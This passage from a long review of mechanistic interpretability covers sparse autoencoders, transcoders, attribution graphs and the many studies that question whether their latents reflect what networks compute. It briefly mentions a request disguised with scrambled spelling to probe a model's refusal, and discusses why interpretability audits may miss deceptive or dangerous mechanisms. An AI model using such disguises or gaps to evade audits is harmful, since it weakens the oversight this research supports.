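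For ordinary text, researchers would need another trained network to represent the distribution. Christiano concedes that ARC would then have to care about how well that network's representation generalises, but he considers this separate from the problem of analysing the model. ARC said in June 2026 that it had spent very little time on concrete versions of the problem, although it now thinks it can divide the work into well-defined technical questions.

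## Sparse autoencoders and the case that they supply understanding

An explanation that met ARC's standard could predict a network's accuracy and still be unreadable. Researchers who build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead try to turn a model's activations into a list that people can read. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of the method in language processing alone.

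If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is the sum of a few directions from a long list. It may then be possible to work out the list from many activation vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) equates this task with a well-known problem called sparse dictionary learning.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer that researchers train on the activations of another model. The procedure has four steps:

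1. **Collect.** Run the model on a large body of text and record the activation vector x at one place in the model, such as the middle of the residual stream, for every token.
2. **Encode.** Pass x to the SAE's hidden units, which usually far outnumber the dimensions of x. These units are its latents. Latent i computes fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).
3. **Decode.** Each latent has a direction dᵢ. Add up the directions in proportion to the latents' activations to get a reconstruction, x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
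4. **Train.** Adjust the SAE's weights, but not the model's, to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and λ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses this version of the loss. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activations small and the directions long.

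For example, suppose an SAE has three latents for the three features stored in two dimensions as the corners of a triangle. It has found the right directions and uses them for both encoding and decoding. Its constants are zero and λ is 0.1.

| Features present | Activation vector | Latents | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
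| second at 0.8 | (−0.4, 0.69) | 0, 0.8, 0 | (−0.4, 0.69) | 0 | 0.08 |
| first and second at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The SAE handles single features perfectly but recovers only half of the pair. It could fix this with a fourth latent that points along (0.5, 0.87), and with constants that keep the other latents at zero when this one is active. The last row would then have no error and a penalty of 0.1. Even an encoder that correctly set the first two latents to 1 would do worse, because its penalty would be 0.2. So if the pair is common enough, training favours a latent for the combination, even though the network stores only three features. This is one reason not to use "latent" and "feature" interchangeably.

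The penalty also makes activations smaller than they should be. In the first row, lowering an activation from 1 to 0.95 would add 0.0025 to the error but take 0.005 off the penalty. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer designs that avoid this. For example, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a latent stays at zero, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents for each input.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the SAE over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms, partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have a similar ability to recover features. The same worry applies to flexible maps in causal abstraction, which can perform computation that is then attributed to the network.

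### The results that made the method popular

Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and decomposed its activations into 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and no single neuron had the same function. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

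In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning that none of 10 million sampled tokens activated them. One of the remaining latents represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

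### Naming latents and scoring the names

Training produces numbered latents without names. A person can name one by reading the passages that activate it, but nobody can do this for millions of latents, so researchers use language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they showed a language model 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a short description. One latent was active in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat". The model described it as active on words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Naming a million latents this way would cost about $200.

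The name depends on which passages are used to choose it. A name based only on the latent's strongest activations tends to be precise but to miss weaker cases, while one based on the whole range of activations can be too broad to mean much.

A second model then uses the name to make predictions, and their accuracy is the name's score. There are several versions of this test:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations.
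- In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.
- In intervention scoring, researchers alter the latent while the model writes, and check whether the resulting text makes the name easier to predict.

The last test concerns what a latent does rather than when it is active. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made the model produce words related to reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that the passages that activate a latent can't show what it does, and read its effects from the weights instead. By their criteria, only about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models push the output towards a coherent group of tokens. Others may change which positions the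 next layer attends to, an effect that no list of tokens would show. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested descriptions of both inputs and effects. Its names predicted activations best for latents in the first layer, but those latents had less clear effects on the output than latents much deeper in the model.

A latent's name can also score well because of a flaw in the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. The software had marked more tokens in passages that didn't activate the latent than in those that did, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. A rule that ignored the name and only counted marks was 96.9% accurate when given the number to look for. Language models that read the names were 83.8% accurate. The names do contain information, though. On ordinary stretches of text without this flaw,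 one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it was given the right names and 0.01 when the names were shuffled. Chen didn't find that published rankings of latents or SAEs were wrong, but a high score is weak evidence that a name is accurate unless it beats every rule that ignores the name.

Researchers have made the tests harder in response to such problems. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models test each other's descriptions, using some passages that activate a similar latent but not the one being described. But *DECODE* (2026) warns that latents can each look fine while sharing a problem that doesn't show up in their individual scores.

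### Linking latents together

In Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, a list of named latents gives the entities but not the activities. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, likewise say that finding the building blocks isn't enough and that people also need to know how the blocks interact.

It is hard to trace an effect through an MLP block using SAE latents. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that each latent is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and a researcher would have to keep track of all of them. They propose replacing the block with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to reproduce the block's output from its input using only a few active latents.

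Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ),

where a(k) holds the activations of the latents at layer k, and the W's hold their output weights. They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and, with 30 million latents, for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they put the largest transcoder in place of the research model's MLP blocks, it chose the same next token on half of the test prompts.

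This is too inaccurate to rely on, so they correct it separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong, and fix the attention patterns at the values the model computed. The corrected version matches the model's output on that prompt exactly. It also makes the direct effect of one latent on another easy to calculate:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

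The weight adds up all the paths from s to t that pass through no other latent. For example, if a latent for Texas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a latent that promotes the word "Austin", it adds 1 to the second latent's input. An attribution graph uses these effects to link the latents, tokens, error nodes and outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Software removes the least influential parts, and researchers then group similar latents by hand.

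### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". The model might have identified the state first or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contained both routes. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which promoted "Austin" together with latents that promote naming a capital. The graph also contained direct links from Dallas to "Austin".

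A graph describes the replacement, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, the latents for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, Haiku gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

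The last result is the most convincing because, as in a good interchange intervention, the new answer is wrong for the original question but is the one the two-step explanation implies.

The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present later replications and extensions of the method by researchers at five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applies the method to ESM2, a model of protein sequences, and recovers 82–89% of the model's performance. That figure measures how well the replacement model does the task, which it could do well using a different mechanism from ESM2's.

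### The argument in five premises

The case that these methods supply understanding needs five premises:

1. Networks represent concepts as sparse directions in activation space.
2. An SAE or transcoder recovers those directions.
3. The names that people or language models give to the latents are correct.
4. The links between latents explain the model's behaviour.
5. Whoever knows all this understands the network.

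Templeton and colleagues treat the first premise as a hypothesis and present SAEs as the natural method for those who accept it. Each premise depends on the earlier ones. For instance, if a latent matches nothing in the network, its name describes only the SAE. Researchers have tested the first three premises most, but the last two could be false even if the first three are true.

### What the links leave out

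The Dallas experiment supports premise 4 for one prompt. There are several reasons to doubt that the premise holds in general.

The first problem is reconstruction error, which averages 21.7% in Haiku's largest transcoder. The graph represents this error as error nodes, which affect later parts of the graph but which nothing in the graph explains. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest to error nodes. The problem is worse for unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for a program that searches for passwords. Haiku refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

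The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this prediction, but not that attention picked out "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". That is the interesting step, and older methods could explain it. In another case, Haiku had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer to a latent that was active just after the correct option, but didn't show how the model recognised that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases like these the graphs are "essentially useless".

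Sometimes an inactive latent explains a model's output. Haiku has latents that by default lead it to reply that it can't answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher would need to know why the default latents stayed off, but the graphs include only active latents. The Anthropic researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works for someone who already suspects which prompts to compare.

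A more recent objection is that the links may describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. For example, suppose three latents form a chain in which each activates the next. If the first can write the outputs of all three, the penalty applies to one active latent instead of three. The study also reports preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour in real language models.

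This bias makes graphs look too shallow, so it casts little doubt on the two-step route from Dallas to Austin, which appeared despite the bias and passed the Sacramento test. The direct route is more suspect because it could be partly an artefact of the bias.

Interventions reduce some of these doubts. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents one at a time and measured the effects on other latents. The influence predicted by the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects, so the links are informative on average. One layer after a change, the corrected replacement and the real model respond in similar directions, but discrepancies build up over later layers.

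The interventions in the case studies are also coarse. Researchers usually push a whole group of latents to negative values, in the range of layers where this has the largest effect. Such unnatural activations may work through idle pathways, as in the interpretability illusions. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore don't accept a successful edit as proof of a circuit. At a minimum, they recommend an edit that leaves the reconstruction error in place:

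h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where h is the original activation vector, z and z′ are the latents before and after the edit, and D holds their directions. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of the edit with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction. They also want tests of each proposed link and of alternative pathways.

### From one prompt to the whole model

Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of a microprocessor, but their analyses failed to explain it. A defender of premise 5 could reply that the parts of an attribution graph have names, whereas the transistors had none. This seems right, within limits. The Dallas graph let people foresee the effect of swapping Texas for California without calculating, which is what de Regt asks of an intelligible theory, but it explained only one answer.

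The attention patterns and error nodes change with every prompt, so each prompt needs its own graph. A transcoder also has fixed weights between its latents, which could in principle describe the model on all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found these weights hard to read because of interference. Millions of latents share the residual stream, and two latents that are never active together can have a large weight between them that never affects the output. For example, many of the strongest connections to a latent that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games. The connections made more sense when pairs that are often active together counted more. But this adjustment misses cases in which one latent consistently suppresses another, and it relies on sampled activations as well as the weights.

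They had more success with addition, where they could examine every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses some latents for the final digit (6 + 9 ends in 5) and others for the approximate size of the total, and these combine to give 95. Other sums are organised the same way, so latents that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from latents for 7 + 8 as well as for 6 + 9. This comes much closer to explaining a general ability, though it is still incomplete. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

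Outside arithmetic, the latents can also make a general mechanism look like many separate ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders had even more specific latents, so adding latents to reduce reconstruction error can make this problem worse.

The explanations may also be too large to grasp. After pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and an experienced reader usually needs one to two hours to understand it in outline. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that useful sparse features in some models don't imply that every behaviour has a compact circuit. It adds that a failed search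 doesn't show that the model lacks a meaningful variable, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or dictionary size.

Attribution graphs don't yet let people predict a model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs, as Sharkey and colleagues would want, and the Anthropic researchers don't claim that they do. The researchers write that if they searched a model for dangerous mechanisms and found none, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem.

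## Whether sparse-autoencoder features belong to the network

An attribution graph can't be better than the latents it links. An SAE's training objective doesn't depend on how the network produced the activations or what it does with them next, so a latent could match something the network represents or be a by-product of the SAE's training. In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that are easy to confuse: that a dictionary recovers the structure it was meant to find, that its latents have accurate descriptions, that they capture computation the model uses, and that they are useful for some task. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

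### Retraining from a different seed

If SAEs discovered a network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed.

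Latents have no natural order, so an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

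Some of the unshared latents look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The algorithm's best match for it in the other SAE was a latent for characters inside longer words, with a similarity of 0.10. Training more SAEs reduced the share of latents without a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

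Longer training increased the overlap between the SAEs' features, but adding latents reduced it, which is evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries will converge on one true list. ReLU SAEs shared more features with each other than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found an overlap of more than 90%.

One response is to make consistency a goal of training. Paulo and Belrose mention that Marks and colleagues improved TopK SAEs by training two from different seeds and forcing them to align. However, forced agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between SAEs trained independently, and two SAEs with the same bias could agree on the same mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn that a latent's recurrence doesn't validate its meaning.

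Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. A description doesn't have to be unique to be true, as the different ways of dividing up the toy network showed. That defence seems good enough for someone who wants hypotheses to test. It is less useful to an auditor who wants to confirm that nothing a model represents is dangerous, because the latent that matters might appear only in an SAE trained with another seed.

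### Concepts that form curves

Some of the instability may arise because certain concepts aren't single directions. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues recorded activations of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as a day, a temperature or a colour. The activations lay along smooth curves or surfaces (manifolds), with similar values close together. The days of the week formed a loop. When the researchers moved activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the shape appears to affect what the model does.

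An invented example shows how this could lead SAEs to learn different latents. Suppose a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock, and an SAE has three latents for it but can use only one at a time. One SAE might learn directions for midnight, 8 am and 4 pm, and another for 4 am, noon and 8 pm. If all times are equally common, each SAE explains about 71% of the variance, so training doesn't favor either. But the closest directions in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's criterion the SAEs have no latents in common. Yet both describe the same circle, and the network represents noon and midnight no differently from other times.

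Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. The alternative is capture, in which a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the whole shape and varies smoothly along it. In tests on artificial shapes in 128 dimensions, capture worked best with about four active latents per input. With more, many redundant latents responded to each point and became less specific, which they call dilution. They found that SAEs tend to learn a fragmented mixture of capture and tiling. They therefore recommend looking for groups of latents that tend to be active together or exclude each other, although they consider this unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things.

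One defense of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that many negative findings about them come from reading latents one at a time. This defense gives up the premise that networks represent each concept as a direction. It also shows only that concepts represented as curves can cause SAEs trained from different random seeds to learn different latents, not how much of the disagreement they do cause. For example, a latent for country names in Supreme Court citations isn't obviously part of any curve.

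### Larger dictionaries

Latents also change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If latents only split like this, dictionary size would only change the level of detail, and any size would be legitimate.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents between SAEs of different sizes and measured the effect on reconstruction. They mainly used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, 657 of the latents in the SAE with 1,536, including one for "make sure", had no close match in the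 SAE with 768.

Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents from smaller SAEs. The sparsity penalty can favour a single latent for a common combination of features, as it did when three features shared two dimensions. For example, using one latent for "blue square" is sparser than using one for "blue" and one for "square", even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

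To check whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of another SAE's 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions.

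Leask and colleagues recommend trying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. They are unsure whether any canonical set of units exists, and they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### The letter S and the word "short"

A more serious problem arises when one property implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "is the word 'short'" as (0, 1), so that "snake" produces (1, 0) and "short" produces (1, 1). An SAE could learn one latent for each property. Or it could give the second latent the direction (1, 1) and give the first latent the encoder weights (1, −1), which switch it off on "short". With λ at 0.1, the penalties are:

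| Word | Latents, one per property | Penalty | Latents, second absorbs first | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.1 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0, 1 | 0.14 |

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a network's activations with few active latents. It could represent "short" with two latents, one for words that start with S and one for "short" itself, or it could build the S information into the "short" latent and leave the first latent off. Both versions can reconstruct "snake" and "short" exactly, but training prefers the second because it uses fewer active latents. A researcher who saw the first latent respond to "snake", "stone" and "seven" would name it "starts with S" and might never notice that it misses "short".

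Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure and found this case in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a probe used to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But it was also about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of that direction.

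The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Switching off latent 1085 hurt the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085 beforehand, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model used the information that "short" starts with S, but a latent named for something else carried it.

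Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. In artificial data, an SAE recovered four features perfectly when they were independent, but began to absorb one of them when another occurred only alongside it. Absorption can therefore happen even when a network represents every concept as a sparse direction.

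*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a latent that responds to 95% of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Missing a few of these tokens is harmless, but a latent for deception with similar gaps could be worse than none, because people would trust it. So an inactive latent isn't good evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information.

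Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce absorption. They are trained so that the first few latents reconstruct the activations as well as they can alone, as does each larger set containing them, up to the full dictionary. In the example above, if the first latent also had to reconstruct the activations as well as it could alone, switching it off on "short" would raise the squared error from 1 to 2 but reduce the penalty by only 0.06.

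This helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) scored Matryoshka SAEs out of 100, where a higher score means less absorption. With 20 active latents on Gemma-2-2B, the score was 90.8. They raised it to 94.6 by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with dots, which breaks up common word combinations. With 80 active latents, the same change lowered the score from 99.0 to 97.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that even in principle, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together unless it makes further assumptions.

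### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B without masking. These explained 54% of the variance with 20 active latents and 70% with 160. Larger dictionaries explain more, but it matters whether the unexplained part consists of more features of the same kind.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct into features missing from the dictionary, other error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and nonlinear error that no linear function can predict. The nonlinear error was harder for further SAEs to learn and seemed to contain fewer undiscovered linear features. Choosing the latents' activations more carefully for each input reduced it only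 slightly. It also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs only on clinical text, so that they could use all their latents for one subject. These SAEs had less reconstruction error than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. This suggests that SAE error comes partly from limited capacity and partly from structure that sums of directions don't fit well. Curved concepts are a plausible cause of the second part, but neither study establishes this.

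### Random networks and random dictionaries

If latents describe what a network has learned, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should score much worse. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector. A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored them with fuzzing, which tests whether a description identifies the right tokens.

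In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

The control suggests that an SAE can learn a latent for "bank" even from a random network, because the network still gives every occurrence of the word the same starting vector and passes some trace of it from layer to layer. "Active on the word 'bank'" is then an accurate description of the latent. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if latents were becoming more abstract. In random models, it tended to stay low. So the SAEs did find something different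 in trained networks, but the standard scores didn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what training adds.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with three restricted kinds:

- **Random directions.** The latents' directions stay at random values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
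- **Near-random directions.** Each direction can move, but it must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Random encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the directions.

The near-random SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. In one design, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. In another, descriptions of their latents were 88% accurate, compared with 90%. They also matched or beat ordinary SAEs at causal editing. An edit might make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

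"Near-random" overstates how random these directions are. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a real feature, about 30 times as high. These SAEs also learned when each latent should be active, which is what the test of descriptions measures. The stricter versions, with random directions or a random encoder, did clearly worse. They explained about 60% of the variance, and with a random encoder only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Even so, the best single latent for detecting a concept was right 70% of the time with random directions, the same as in an ordinary SAE. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

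Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

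TopK did best here, although it was the less stable design in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, so a design can be better at recovering the true features yet less stable across seeds. Its success may depend on knowing how many features are active, which nobody knows for a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of latents it kept rose from 20 to 50.

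### Whether the benchmarks can tell

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports that reading. Chanin audited the quality tests in SAEBench, now the standard suite, by rerunning them on the same SAE, tracking their scores during training, and comparing those scores with the ground truth on artificial data.

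Two tests that switch off selected latents and measure the effect on probes failed badly. In some settings their scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE was better. With 50 latents switched off, one test's score varied by 23% between runs on the same SAE. The most reliable test used small sets of latents to classify text from 113 datasets, up from five datasets in an older version, and its score varied by only 0.2%.

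Even good tests often failed to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the four kinds better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can be good even when an SAE recovers few of the true features. On several of the other measures, a different kind scored best with each seed.

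This weakens claims of progress. For example, masking improved one score on Pythia by 2.3 points, but that score comes from the test Chanin found noisiest. On another SAE, single runs of that test could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 4 to 8 points. This also weakens some of the evidence against SAEs. If a test can barely distinguish good SAEs from slightly worse ones, a near-tie between an ordinary SAE and a near-random one may reflect the test's imprecision more than any similarity between the two.

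### Splitting the weights

A more basic objection is that activations alone don't determine what a network computes, so no method that uses only activations can reveal it. For example, changing the toy network's output weights from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) would make it return the smaller of its two inputs instead of the larger. For 3 and 5, it would give 1.5 + 2.5 − 1 = 3. Both networks have the same stream, so an SAE trained on it would be the same for both, even though they compute different functions.

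Defenders of SAEs can reply that people can still consult the weights afterwards. Liu and Deng did this to predict which tokens a latent promotes. To check their predictions, they switched off latents they expected to promote a coherent group of tokens, then did the same with similar-sized latents that had no such group. Switching off the first kind had the larger effect on the predicted token in 88–100% of pairs, usually by a wide margin.

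This is good evidence that these latents' directions affect the model's output, but weaker evidence that the model uses each one as a unit. Any vector that lines up with the output weights for "cold" will raise the score for "cold", whether the model uses that vector as a unit or the SAE assembled it from several others.

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced an early version in 2025 and demonstrated it on toy models. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for components that meet three requirements:

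1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs only a few of them on any given input, and switching off the rest leaves its output unchanged.
3. Each component is as simple as possible.

The toy network's fifteen weights divide into three components: neuron 1 with its input and output weights, neuron 2 with its own, and the final output weights. When the inputs are 3 and 5, neuron 1 contributes nothing, so the network needs only the other two components, and it can do without neuron 2 when they are 7 and 4. These components are pieces of the mechanism, whereas an SAE's latents are directions in activation space. The two networks that share a stream but give opposite answers would have different components. The first requirement also rules out an unexplained remainder in the weights.

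Starting from the weights doesn't rule out rival decompositions, because a list of numbers can be written as a sum in endless ways. Someone could instead put both neurons into a single component that computes the gap. The network would then need all fifteen weights on every input, compared with nine when the neurons are separate, so the method would separate them. But both descriptions of the toy network are true, and the method selects one because of its second and third requirements, much as an SAE favors "blue square" because of its sparsity penalty. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", and the decomposition this method selects isn't guaranteed to do that.

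## Whether readable neurons amount to an understood network

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that neurons had always been the right parts of a network to read. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition are both based on the opposite view. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

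The evidence that people can read most of a network's neurons is fairly good. Much of the excitement came from inferring that they therefore understand the network, or soon will, and that inference needs its own argument.

### The misread neurons

Cammarata helped find some of the examples he now rejects. The best known is the neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

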